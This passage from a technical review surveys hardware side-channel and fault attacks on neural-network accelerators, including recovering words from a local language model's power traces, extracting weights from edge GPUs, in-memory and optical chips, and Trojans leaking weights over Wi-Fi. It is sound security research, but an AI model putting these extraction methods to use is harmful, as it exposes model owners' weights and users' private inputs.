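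The team recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and turned each trace into a picture of its frequencies over time. Instead of using CPA, they trained an image-recognition network to identify the word from each picture. It was correct for 97.2% of new traces, and for 89% when trained on only 250 traces per word.

That network can only output one of its 50 training words. In a second attack, the team trained a network to estimate h from the trace, then multiplied the estimate by the public W to rank the whole vocabulary. For the 50 training words, the right token came first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words outside the training data, the right token never came first, but it was among the top 100 in 67% of traces, compared with 0.08% for a random ranking. Near misses can also reveal the topic of a conversation. When the word was "clinic",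 an earlier version of the attack suggested "doctor" and "patient", from which an eavesdropper could infer that the conversation was about health.

Because h also depends on the user's prompt, the attack used a third network to reconstruct the prompt from h. The reconstructed prompt contained the sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. The failures were often close, such as "influen" for "influenza".

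The prompt result is the weakest of the three. Every prompt in the test told the model to say only "hello" and then the sensitive word. That word was the only part of the prompt that changed, and the model repeated it in the reply, so recovering it is much easier than recovering a question in someone's own words. The team also made the attack easier by keeping the processor at a fixed speed and having the device signal when the last step began. The test traces came from the same collection as the training traces, so the results don't show how well an attack prepared on one device works on another. The team did not test a GPU.

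Even so, the result matters for people who run a language model at home for privacy, because someone who can attach a probe to the device and prepare for particular words has a realistic chance of detecting those words.

### Why a whole network is harder to steal than a key

In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues published the most sceptical study of weight theft so far. Several of them, including Horvath, had worked on the BarraCUDA or Kraken attacks.

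They simulated an attacker who can measure, without noise, how many bits are 1 or how many change at each step. The attacker knows the network's design and recovers the weights from the first layer to the last, using previously recovered weights even when they are wrong. The targets were trained networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For comparison, the team ran the same kind of attack on the cipher AES.

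| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (the first round) | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000, for a copy with the same accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for a copy with the same accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

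The three network results are for approximate copies. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the attacker could not recover every weight of the small network exactly.

The number of traces an attack needs depends far more on a network's depth than on its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, but ResNet-18 has nearly twice as many layers, and 200,000 traces were not enough for it. Within VGG-11, the second layer took about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

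The number of traces quadruples between the 8-layer and 11-layer networks. If it kept growing at that rate, 21 layers would take about 2 million traces, though two networks are too few for a reliable forecast. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used more than $5,000 worth of computing, so ten times as many traces might cost about $50,000. A determined company or government could afford that, but a real attacker has the bigger problem of not being able to get perfect traces.

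### Rounding and repetition

Rounding is one reason for the difficulty. The networks in the study use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is wider for large numbers than for small ones. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker is deciding between weights of 0.5 and 0.5005. The exact totals would be 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip stores both as 8.5. Because the stored bits are identical, even an attacker with perfect instruments can't tell the two weights apart on that input. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision.

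Collisions become more common as the total grows. The first weight in a sum collides with its nearest neighbour on about a quarter of inputs, the second on about half, and later ones on almost all. The attacker has to keep recording until an input separates the candidates. The largest sums in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have 4,608 terms, so most of their weights come late in the sum.

The other reason is that the data becomes less varied as it moves through the network. A cipher scrambles its input into random-looking output, which gives CPA many different values to compare. An image network instead gradually discards the differences between one cat and another, and many of the numbers in its deeper layers are zero. If a weight is multiplied by only a few different inputs, several guesses at its value may fit the measurements equally well.

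Real photographs gave somewhat better results than the random inputs that earlier attackers had used, because they produced more variety in the deeper layers. The attacker can also observe each weight at the position in the picture where its inputs vary most. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

An attacker can also recover weights with the wrong sign, because when all the inputs to a sum are positive, reversing the sign of every weight in it hardly changes the predicted pattern. In the last layer of the small network, such a reversal made the stolen copy consistently misclassify one class of picture. The attacker can easily repair this by testing the copy on a few labelled pictures and switching the signs back.

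### Why an approximate copy is enough

Unlike a cipher key, a neural network's weights can be slightly wrong and still work. When rounding causes an attacker using CPA to confuse two weights, their values are nearly equal, and using 0.5005 in place of 0.5 will rarely change how the network classifies an image.

The network also removes some errors as it runs. Rounding can absorb a small error when the chip adds the next product. In one test, Qaiss and colleagues changed a single weight by the smallest step, and within a few additions more than 80% of the running totals were the same as before. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero has a similar effect, because a slightly wrong negative number still becomes zero. CPA can't find the weight for an input that is always zero, but that weight doesn't affect the result.

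An approximate copy can be as useful for sabotage as an exact one. Misleading images designed on a copy made from 5,000 perfect traces fooled the original about as often as images designed on an exact replica.

Extracting only part of a network still has some value. The attacker can tell where the extraction starts to fail because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. They can keep the layers before that point and train the rest, which takes much less data than training the whole network from scratch.

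### With realistic noise

A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the small network about a hundredfold. To find a realistic noise level, the team adjusted the noise until their simulation matched BarraCUDA's success rate under the same helpful assumptions. They then dropped those assumptions and attacked a trained network, EfficientNet-B0.

With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attacker got 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly right, and 1.7% of the second layer's. Recovering all of the first layer would therefore take more traces. A camera that runs its network ten times a second would take about two weeks to produce 12.24 million. An attacker who owns the camera could wait that long, but would still fail to recover the second layer.

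This result isn't conclusive. The noise level comes from an attack that Kraken has since improved on, and the simulated attacker, unlike Kraken's, doesn't add up the signals from a whole group of calculations. A stronger attacker would also learn more from the same traces.

The study also covers only floating-point networks. Edge devices often run networks with 8-bit integer weights, which avoid this kind of rounding and give an attacker far fewer values to guess. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer networks may be easier to attack and leave the question to future work. This is a large gap for edge devices, although the loss of variety in deeper layers would presumably occur in integer networks too.

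Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. NNLeak may be a counterexample, because Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as an attack that extracts full models from accelerators on reprogrammable chips. The two statements can both be true if the NNLeak networks were shallow or untrained.

### What is practical today

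| What the attacker wants | Access | How far attackers have got |
|---|---|---|
| The network's design | Usually possession or opening, sometimes proximity | Practical for common designs |
| The user's inputs | Possession or opening | Practical on simple chips when the attacker knows the network |
| Words in a model's reply | Possession, or a moment to attach a probe | Successful in the laboratory for words the attacker has prepared for |
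| Weights in the first layers | Opening | Successful on edge GPUs, with a known design and much patience |
| A working copy of a whole trained network | Possession or opening | Successful on microcontrollers, but not convincingly on a modern accelerator |
| Weights from a metre away | Proximity | A detectable signal, but no theft |

If the memory holds readable weights, a thief who wants the whole network would do better with the cold-boot attack described earlier, which copies the later layers as easily as the early ones.

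Private data, such as a medical image or a question to a language model, may exist only briefly while the device works on it, whereas a file of weights sits in storage for months. Horvath, Lauret and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Their concern is theft of the model, but a probe left in place could also record signals from every patient's scan.

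## Reading weights from chips that compute in memory

An in-memory accelerator multiplies inside the memory cells that hold the weights. Of the hardware that has been tested, it is the most similar to an optical accelerator, because both keep the weights in place while the inputs pass through, and both often compute with analog signals.

Computing in memory removes one easy target, the bus to a separate memory chip. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, note that an in-memory chip can hold the whole model and restrict attempts to read it out, which makes it a "black box" to its users. But a weight that never moves affects the chip's power draw the same way every time. In their simulations, power traces revealed the type, order and size of a network's layers, though not its weights.

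### How a memory array multiplies

A memory array is a grid of cells with a wire along each row and another down each column. In the simplest analog version, each weight is the conductance of a cell, meaning how much current the cell passes per volt. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. A cell in row i and column j passes a current of VᵢGᵢⱼ, and the currents add up in the column wire:

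Iⱼ = Σ VᵢGᵢⱼ, summed over the rows i.

Each column current is one entry of the output, which an analog-to-digital converter turns into a number.

If a conductance of 100 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, the chip stores the earlier matrix, with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), as conductances of 75 and 25 microsiemens. For an input of (1, 0), it applies 0.2 volts to the first row and none to the second. The first column then carries 0.2 × 75 = 15 microamperes and the second carries 0.2 × 25 = 5 microamperes, in the same proportion as the weights 0.75 and 0.25.

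This current comes from the chip's power supply, so an attacker can measure it there, but only as a total. A row with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would also draw 20 microamperes. To recover individual weights, the attacker has to separate each column's current from the total.

In a digital in-memory chip, the cells store the weights as bits. Extra transistors multiply each bit by a bit of the input, and a tree of adders sums the products. The answers are exact and the chip needs no converters, but the adders leak information in the same way as other digital logic.

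### A brain scan from a real chip

*Late Breaking Results* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, DATE 2026) presented the first power attack measured on a fabricated analog in-memory circuit. Earlier attacks on analog designs relied on simulated power traces. *PowerGAN* (2023), for example, reconstructed users' inputs from them.

The circuit, made in a 28-nanometre process, multiplies 256 inputs by 32 columns of 6-bit weights. It keeps the weights in SRAM, an ordinary type of on-chip memory, and adds up electric charge instead of steady currents. It processes the inputs one bit at a time, starting with the least significant bit. The team put a 10-ohm resistor in each of two supply lines and measured the voltage across each resistor while the circuit ran the first layer of an image-recognition network on a brain MRI scan.

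For each position in the image, the circuit processes eight sets of bits, one for each binary digit of the pixels' brightness. A set with more 1s makes more of the circuit active, which produces a higher peak in the current. The attacker scales the peaks to between 0 and 1 and uses each as an estimate, aⱼ, of the share of 1s among the bits worth 2ʲ. The estimated brightness is then

b = Σ 2ʲaⱼ, summed over j from 0 to 7.

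With perfect estimates, b would be the average brightness of the 3 × 3 patch of pixels the network examines at that position, so even a perfect attack produces a slightly blurred image. Reconstruction from the true bits scored 0.92 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Reconstructions from the measured traces scored 0.68 and 0.71, and still showed all the characteristic structures of the scan.

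The attacker has to know the circuit's dimensions and its bit-by-bit scheme, and could learn both by dismantling another copy of the chip. The attack requires physical access only to the supply pins of a packaged chip, so someone who has a medical device could open its case and connect the resistors without exposing the bare chip.

The scores are for a single image, and the team recovered the input, not the weights. The result is good evidence that analog in-memory chips can leak private data, but it doesn't show that a thief could copy the model.

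### All the weights, in simulation

Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, mostly at Delft University of Technology, targeted the weights in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (2024). They attacked a small digital design for a 40-nanometre process, with 4-bit weights and a single adder tree. The attacker chooses the inputs so that only one weight at a time reaches the adders.

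The power draw then depends on how many 1s the weight contains. The attacker sorts the readings into five groups, for zero to four 1s, with k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each reading to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The weights in two of the groups are then known, because 0 (0000) is the only 4-bit number with no 1s and 15 (1111) is the only one with four.

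To tell apart the weights in the other groups, the attacker lets a known weight through at the same time, so that the adders compute the sum of the two. Four weights contain three 1s, and adding 1 separates them:

| Weight | In binary | After adding 1 | 1s in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0111 | 1000 | 1 |
| 11 | 1011 | 1100 | 2 |
| 13 | 1101 | 1110 | 3 |
| 14 | 1110 | 1111 | 4 |

The attacker first has to find a weight of 1, and can do so by adding 15. Adding 15 to the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 16, 17, 19 and 23, which contain one, two, three and four 1s in binary. The six weights with two 1s take more than one addition to tell apart, because the sum of two 4-bit numbers never has more than four 1s.

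Mir and colleagues recovered 100% of the weights, but from a gate-level simulation without noise. They did not test the attack with noise, but argue that it would still work because the groups are far enough apart.

Parallel hardware could be a bigger obstacle. The full-size design they based theirs on has 64 units, each with its own adder tree. If the units share their inputs, selecting one row releases 64 weights at once, and a measurement at the power supply captures them all mixed together. On the reprogrammable chip described earlier, correlation power analysis began to fail when about eight multipliers ran in parallel.

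Designers can also make the attack harder. *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital in-memory chip with protections against side-channel attacks and bus probing. According to MIT News, the team tried millions of times to attack its own chip and could not extract any of the model or data.

### Reading the converters

An analog array has no adder tree to attack. In *TraceFormer*, Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025) argue that its weak point is the analog-to-digital converter, which is full of switching transistors. Many chips save space by sharing one converter among several columns. If the attacker puts a voltage on only one row, a shared converter measures one weight at a time, so the attacker can tell the columns apart.

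The converter in this attack contains an oscillator whose frequency rises with the input voltage and a counter for its pulses. A larger weight makes the counter switch more often. The team recorded 25,600 power traces, 100 for each possible 8-bit output, and trained a neural network to read the output from a trace. The network was 93% accurate on new traces.

The measurements came from real hardware that stood in for an in-memory chip. A reprogrammable chip did the counting, a microcontroller imitated the oscillator, and there was no memory array. The experiment shows that an attacker can read a converter, but recovering weights this way is still a proposal.

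*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) points out a difficulty with this approach. Designers set a converter's range to suit the combined current of many cells, so the current from one cell may be too small to register. If an 8-bit converter covers the full current of 256 cells, one cell at its maximum moves the output by about one step. The attacker could then perhaps distinguish a weight of 1 from 0, but not 0.75 from 0.6. A converter with a narrower range would let the attacker distinguish weights that are closer together.

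Wu and colleagues recovered over 90% of the weights in a simulated network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their attacker had already planted a hardware Trojan that disabled every converter except one. The converters used more than 80% of the system's power, which made the remaining one easier to pick out in a measurement of the whole chip.

Weights are easier to read when they have few possible values. In *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, a master's thesis from Delft, Goudzwaard (2025) worked with a 32-by-4 array whose weights could each take only three values, and recovered all of them from the power draw of the array's converters.

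*Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (Sapui, 2026), simulated analog arrays with manufacturing variations and a realistic power supply. Sapui estimates that an attack needs about 25/r² traces, where r is the correlation between predicted and measured power. For a three-layer network, r fell from 0.22 in the first layer to 0.17 in the second and 0.12 in the third, so the attack would need about 520, 870 and 1,740 traces, respectively.

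As in ordinary accelerators, deeper layers are harder to read. An attacker would probably need more traces than the trace counts suggest, since Kraken needed about 100,000 for the first layer of a network on a real edge GPU.

### Weights and errors that survive power-off

SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so a device that keeps its weights in SRAM has to reload them from storage. Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power. Resistive memory stores a value by forming or breaking a thin conducting filament in an insulator. Magnetic memory stores it in the relative magnetic direction of two layers, which changes the cell's resistance.

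A stolen device with non-volatile weights still holds the model months later, so the thief doesn't have to chill the memory or work quickly, as a cold-boot attack requires. Wu and colleagues note that a thief can probe the cells directly, although probing one may damage its neighbours. The device can encrypt the weights before it shuts down, but it may not have enough time if the thief cuts the power suddenly. At least one layer also has to stay unencrypted while the network runs.

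The errors an attacker causes can also persist, whereas in most fault attacks on ordinary chips the attacker has to disturb every computation they want to corrupt. Sapui tested a commercial magnetic memory chip by briefly shorting its power supply to ground during a write. The chip was vulnerable for only 40 to 60 nanoseconds of each write, and single glitches often failed. Of 50 series of glitches that did cause an error, 42 left an error that survived 100 readings and at least five power cycles, and only a clean write removed it. Most errors changed one to three bits within a single byte.

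Running the computation again would not reveal such an error, because the second run uses the same wrong value. The device would have to check the stored values, for example by reading each one back after writing it.

The memory in the experiment held keys for the cipher AES, not weights. AES derives a series of round keys from its main key, and Sapui corrupted one of the round keys. Because the error persisted, the attacker could collect as many faulty outputs as needed. According to the thesis, comparing 12 to 17 pairs of correct and faulty outputs was enough to recover the full key.

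That figure seems more likely to apply to one byte of the key than to all 16. In the thesis's equations, an error in one byte of the second-to-last round key changes only one byte of the output. The attacker would presumably need more errors to find the other 15 bytes. Even so, the attack requires few resources, and the key might decrypt a stored model.

Sapui argues that the same method could corrupt stored weights. This is plausible because the memory writes weights and keys the same way, but the thesis did not test it. The glitch works only during a write. An accelerator that runs a finished model may write its weights once at the factory and then only during updates, so the attacker would have to wait for an update or force one. The test board also isolated the memory's power supply, which let Sapui disturb the memory without crashing the processor.

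The thesis also covers spiking chips, whose artificial neurons communicate in short pulses. In simulations of flexible spiking circuits, the current followed the pulse rate closely enough to reveal the class of input the network was processing. The attacker scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What carries over to optics

The converter attack carries over best to optical accelerators, because they also need converters to read their results. An attacker who controls the inputs can send light into a single channel, and the outputs then form one column of the weight matrix. In the earlier two-beam example, an input of (1, 0) gives 0.75 and 0.25. An attacker who could read those values from the converters' power draw would not need the phase settings. However, detectors that measure only the power of the light would hide the signs of the weights.

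In an analog memory array, the power supply drives current through the weights, so the total current depends on both the weights and the inputs. A mesh of MZIs doesn't leak in the same way, because a laser supplies the light, and light passing through a phase shifter hardly changes the current in its heater. The heater's own power use is a separate possible leak.

The attack on the brain scan relied on a circuit that takes its inputs one bit at a time. An optical modulator usually receives the entire number as a single voltage, so an attacker could not take a separate reading for each of the eight bits and add them up. The modulator's driver might still leak the input in another way.

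The Delft attack is relevant to the digital electronics around the optics. On a 64 × 64 mesh, a layer with 512 inputs needs eight partial results for each output, and digital adders can combine them. Each partial result normally mixes 64 weights, but an attacker could reduce one to a single weight by setting all the inputs except one to zero.

Phase shifters with heaters lose their settings when the power goes off, so a thief would find the weights only in a stolen device's storage, not in its optics. Phase-change materials keep their settings without power, so a thief could open the chip, send in their own light and take as long as they liked to measure the weights.

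## Whether a model can be read from an optical chip

No one appears to have published an attack that recovers a whole model from an optical accelerator. This is weak evidence that the hardware is safe, because few researchers have had an optical accelerator to attack.

The closest measured result comes from quantum key distribution, in which two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging extremely faint pulses of light. Its transmitters share many parts with optical accelerators, such as phase modulators, interferometers and the electronics that drive them. People looking for leaks have also studied these transmitters far more than optical accelerators.

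### The driver of an optical transmitter (measured)

Lopes da Costa, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Power-consumption Backdoor in Quantum Key Distribution*, measured the power draw of the chip that controls the modulators in a transmitter at the University of Padua. For either of the two key symbols, the chip sends a voltage pulse in one of two time slots. The team put a 1-ohm resistor in the board's supply line and recorded the voltage across it.

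The supply took about 29 microseconds to respond to a change in load, but the transmitter sent a symbol every 10 nanoseconds, so individual symbols did not show up as steps in the trace. When the team imitated a slower transmitter by repeating each symbol thousands of times, they identified every symbol of an alternating sequence at rates up to 11,000 a second.

At full speed, the team needed a different method. They recorded a million known symbols, sorted them into the 256 possible sequences of eight, and averaged the frequency pattern of the power draw for each sequence. To read an unknown key, they compared each stretch of eight symbols with the 256 patterns and kept only the first symbol of the best match. At best, they got 73.35% of a 200,000-symbol key right, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker would first need control of the transmitter, or an identical copy, to record the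 patterns. The team recorded the patterns and the test keys on the same transmitter, so it is unclear how well patterns from a copy would work.

An accelerator could be an easier target in one respect, because it may load the same weights thousands of times, whereas a key symbol passes through the transmitter only once. If each reading of a bit were right 73% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 readings would be right more than 99% of the time. However, some of the errors probably come from neighbouring symbols. Voting would not remove those errors, because weights usually load in the same order every time and the errors would recur.

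### Stray light (measured in key-distribution chips)

A transmitter for quantum key distribution has to dim its laser until the average pulse contains less than one photon. On a silicon chip, a variable optical attenuator often does this with a diode built around the waveguide. A voltage pushes electrons and holes (places where an electron is missing) into the waveguide, where they absorb some of the light. Some of the electrons and holes also recombine, and a few of these pairs release a photon, as in an LED. Silicon produces only roughly one to ten photons per million recombinations.

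In *Security Risks of VOA-Induced Luminescence in Chip-Based quantum key distribution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this glow from an attenuator 200 micrometres long, on a chip that a commercial foundry had made from its standard components. They blocked the laser, raised the attenuator's voltage from 0 to 2 volts, and counted photons at the chip's outputs. The glow was negligible up to about 0.8 volts and then rose sharply, to about 24 million photons a second at 1.4 volts and 58 million at 2 volts. The higher figure is only about 10 picowatts, or a hundred-millionth of the power of a 1-milliwatt laser beam.

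The paper's abstract gives the wavelength as about 1,107 nanometres, which is the value that theory predicts from silicon's band gap. The measured value was 1,078. To get it, the team sent the glow through an MZI and swept the voltage on its heater. The phase shift from a heater is proportional to the square of the voltage and inversely proportional to the wavelength. By comparing the voltages for the brightest and darkest points with those for a laser at 1,550.82 nanometres, they obtained

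λ = 1,550.82 × (1.26² − 0.66²) / (1.60² − 0.95²) ≈ 1,078 nanometres.

The voltage sweep used steps of 0.01 volts. Changing the 1.26 volts by one step gives a wavelength of 1,102 nanometres instead, so the measurement is compatible with the theory. Either wavelength is far enough from the laser's for a filter to separate it from the laser light.

The danger to the key depends on whether the attenuator comes before or after the encoder. If it comes before, the stray photons pass through the encoder and pick up the same information as the signal. In the worst case that Li and colleagues simulated, this reduced the maximum distance for secure communication from 320 kilometres to 19. If the attenuator comes after the encoder, the stray photons carry no information about the key and only add noise.

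The experiment is consistent with the NEUROPULS claim that light stays close to its waveguide, because Li and colleagues collected the glow at the ends of the waveguides, after it had travelled along them. But the experiment also shows that a chip can contain light that nobody sent into it. Recombination emits light in all directions, so some of the glow presumably misses the waveguide and leaves through the top or bottom of the chip, though the team did not look for light there.

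The risk to an accelerator is an inference. A designer could use attenuators of this kind to store weights, such as the numbers on the diagonal of S. The glow gets brighter as the attenuation increases, so its brightness would reveal the setting. If one in 10,000 of the photons counted at 1.4 volts reached a detector above the chip, the attacker would count about 2,400 in one second. The random error in a photon count is about the square root of the count, which here is 49, or 2%. To get this precision, the attacker would have to separate the glow of one attenuator from that of its neighbours.

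A phase shifter with a simple resistive heater has no diode, so it would not glow this way. Li and colleagues suggest checking other components, including phase modulators and detectors on the chip. Some detectors are already known to emit light. *Quantum key distribution security threat* (2018) analyses "backflash", the flash a single-photon detector emits when it registers a photon. Optical accelerators normally use much brighter light and ordinary photodiodes, so backflash is unlikely to matter for them.

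### Light that the attacker sends in (inferred)

An attacker can also supply the light. In a Trojan-horse attack on quantum key distribution, the eavesdropper shines light into the transmitter and analyses the reflections, which have passed through the elements that encode the key. *Advances towards a Trojan Horse Attack on Chip Scale QKD* (2020) considers this attack on a chip with three MZIs and a phase modulator. Commercial transmitters often have an optical isolator, which lets light out but not in.

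A thief who opened an optical accelerator could send light straight through the mesh while it holds a set of weights. As in the converter attack, lighting each input in turn would reveal the sizes of the weights one column at a time.

Power measurements don't reveal the signs of the matrix entries, but the thief can find them by lighting two inputs at once. In the earlier example, where the first row of the matrix is (0.75, 0.25), an amplitude of 1/√2 in each input gives a power of (0.75 + 0.25)²/2 = 0.5 at the first output. If the 0.25 were negative, the power would be (0.75 − 0.25)²/2 = 0.125. A 64 × 64 mesh would take 64 measurements with one input lit and 63 with two. The thief still couldn't tell whether the signs of an entire row should be reversed, but this makes no difference if the chip's own detectors also measure only power.

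In practice, it is difficult to keep the accelerator running with its package open while aligning new light sources and detectors with the waveguides. To copy the layer described earlier, with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the thief would also have to stop the machine in each of the layer's 128 rounds.

### Heater power (inferred)

Heaters are the most common way to set a phase electrically, according to *Resource-efficient crosstalk mitigation for the high-fidelity operation of photonic integrated circuits* (2025). The phase shift rises in proportion to the heater's power, so someone who can measure the power can estimate the phase. This is an inference from how heaters work, and no one has published a demonstration of it on an accelerator.

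If a shift of 180° takes 20 milliwatts, a heater set to θ uses

power = 20 milliwatts × θ / 180°.

The MZI set to 60° in the earlier example therefore uses about 6.7 milliwatts. An attacker who measures this to within 0.2 milliwatts knows θ to within 1.8°. The MZI passes sin(θ/2) of the amplitude, so the weight must be between 0.486 and 0.514. About 37 intervals of that width fit between 0 and 1, so the reading gives a little over five bits. *SecONN* sets its weights with only 4-bit signals, so a reading this precise would be enough to copy them.

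The first obstacle is measuring each heater separately. A 64 × 64 design has more than 4,000 MZIs, and a measurement at the main power supply gives only their total power. An attacker who opens the package could try to probe the wire to each heater. This may be unnecessary if the controller sets the heaters one after another, because each change would appear as a step in the total power. The steps merge if the controller sets all the heaters at once.

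Manufacturing offsets are another problem. *Large-scale error-tolerant programmable interferometer fabricated by femtosecond laser writing* (2023) describes the phase as αx² + φ₀, where x is the heater's current, α is the heater's strength, and φ₀ is the offset present with no current. The voltages Li and colleagues published show how large φ₀ can be. The two arms of their MZI were meant to be equal, so the output should have been at its brightest or darkest with the heater off. Instead, the first brightest point came at 0.95 volts, where the heater adds about 98° of phase. An attacker who ignored the offset would get every phase on that MZI wrong by at least 80°.

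An attacker can measure the offsets by sending light through the chip. *Scalable machine learning-assisted clear-box characterization for optimally controlled photonic circuits* (2023) reports an average error of 0.1 radians, or 5.7°, for such measurements. With that error, the attacker would know only that the example weight is between about 0.456 and 0.542. This gives them three to four bits of the weight, however precisely they measure the power. Each chip has its own offsets, so measuring those of a second device would not help. The controller's memory should contain the calibration data, but a thief who can read that memory can probably copy the weights from it too.

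Heat from neighbouring heaters also changes the phase. However, *Thermal phase shifters for femtosecond laser written photonic integrated circuits* (2020) explains that this keeps the relation between phase and power linear:

φᵢ = φ₀ᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼPⱼ, summed over all heaters j.

Here Pⱼ is the power of heater j, and cᵢⱼ is how strongly it affects phase i. An attacker who knows the powers and the coefficients can account for unwanted heating by adding up the terms. The chip's designer has the harder task of correcting this heating, which is impossible in some meshes.

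The coefficients can also be very small. *Unveiling gauge-invariant on-chip phases from light intensity* (2026) describes a computer model that ignores heating between neighbours in a programmable mesh. Its predictions differed from the measured outputs by about 0.0045 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Including this heating in the model did not improve the predictions, and the fitted effect was below 0.5% for 90% of heater pairs. Someone with a model like this and a list of heater currents could calculate the chip's matrix fairly accurately, but building the model requires control of the heaters and access to the optical outputs.

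Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum Hacking on an Integrated Continuous-Variable Quantum Key Distribution System*, simulated a related attack on the control circuit of a silicon key-distribution chip. They assumed the circuit draws more power for larger phases, then calculated how much of the key an attacker would learn at accuracies of 30%, 50% and 70%. Because they chose these accuracies in advance, the simulation illustrates the consequences of a leak without providing evidence that one exists.

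Designers can avoid the heater leak by using phase shifters made of lithium niobate, a crystal in which an electric field changes the speed of light. Holding a phase takes almost no power once the electrodes are charged, but the electronics still use power when they change a setting. The Padua transmitter uses lithium niobate modulators, and the chip driving them leaked.

### Converters and the digital chip (measured on other hardware)

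The converters and digital chip of an optical accelerator use the same kinds of transistors as the electronic hardware from which attackers have already read models, so they should leak information in the same ways.

Loading the weights gives an attacker many chances to measure, especially on a small mesh that has to reload them for every input. Correlation power analysis is less suitable here than during multiplication, because the weight moves to the converter without being combined with a number the attacker can vary. An attacker can avoid this problem by recording patterns on a device with known weights, as the Padua team did with known symbols. This method could also work on a slow part of the machine, where the power supply has time to respond to each change.

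A dishonest supplier of the model could make the leak worse. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes work by Meyers and colleagues, who trained a network so that the power draw of a reprogrammable chip followed the network's outputs more closely, without needing to add any circuits. The method reveals the network's outputs instead of its weights, so it threatens the user more than the model's owner.

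A hardware Trojan could copy the weights before they reach the optics. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo et al., 2025) describes one that takes weights from digital memory and hides them in the device's ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions. Every Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan encodes one byte of the model in each transmission by slightly weakening up to eight of the frequencies in this pattern, one for each bit that is a 1. The intended receiver still works normally.

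At 8 bits per weight, the layer with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs would take 524,288 transmissions. A device that sent 1,000 a second would leak the layer's weights in about nine minutes. Barbaza and colleagues estimate that even the largest of their four test models would leak within two hours over a fast, stable connection. The attacker could be 30 to 50 metres away indoors and would never have to touch the device.

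The Trojan added only about 1% to the logic of the wireless design, so it could be hard to find. The circuit board was too small to include an accelerator, and the team supplied the weights from outside, so they demonstrated the hidden channel but not the theft of weights from a working accelerator's memory. The method should apply equally to optical accelerators, which also keep their weights in digital memory.

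### Snooping through a microring (simulated for on-chip networks)

Some experimental processors use light to carry data between their cores. Many wavelengths share one waveguide, and a microring at each destination picks out that destination's wavelength. *Exploiting Process Variations to Secure Photonic NoC Architectures from Snooping Attacks* (Chittamuru, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a Trojan that makes a microring pick up a wavelength meant for another destination.

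Every ring needs a tuning circuit, because manufacturing variations shift its resonance. The Trojan uses this circuit to move the resonance close to the other wavelength. For an ideal ring, the share of the light that it takes is

share = 1 / (1 + (2δ/Δ)²),

where δ is the distance between the resonance and the passing wavelength, and Δ is the width of the resonance. If Δ is 0.1 nanometres and δ is 0.35, the ring takes 2% of the light. Chittamuru and colleagues give a tuning range of up to 1.5 nanometres for electrical tuning and about 6.6 for heating, so a Trojan could easily make such a small adjustment.

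The ring sends the stolen light to a photodetector, and a malicious program on one of the processor's cores can collect the data. The intended receiver gets slightly less light, but still enough to distinguish a 1 from a 0. Checking for a drop in optical power is unreliable because ordinary temperature changes cause similar drops.

Applying this to an accelerator is an inference. In a microring accelerator, a snooping ring placed before the ring that applies the weight would copy the input, which might be private. A snooping ring placed after it could reveal the weight. For example, if the input has a power of 1 and the weight is 0.25, the weight ring diverts 0.25 and the other 0.75 continues along the waveguide. A snooping ring that takes 2% of what continues would receive 0.015. If the weight were 0.75, the snooping ring would receive 0.005.

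An attacker would find it harder to stay hidden in an accelerator than in a network, because the amount of light in an accelerator represents a number. Lightelligence's PACE distinguishes about 195 levels, so on a machine that precise, a 2% loss at full scale is a change of nearly four levels. Regular calibration might reveal that. The same loss would be much easier to miss on Meyer and colleagues' machine, where an error of about 3% remained even after averaging.

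A Trojan in the controller that sets the weights can copy them directly, so it doesn't need to measure the light. Optical snooping would be more useful to a Trojan in another supplier's circuit block that shares a waveguide with the accelerator but has no access to its memory.

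## Corrupting an optical computation with heat or laser light

An attacker who can't copy a model may still be able to make it give wrong answers. Researchers have aimed lasers at electronic chips running neural-network code since 2018. On optical chips, they have measured how heat affects a single element, but the evidence about whole networks comes from simulations.

### Laser faults on electronic networks

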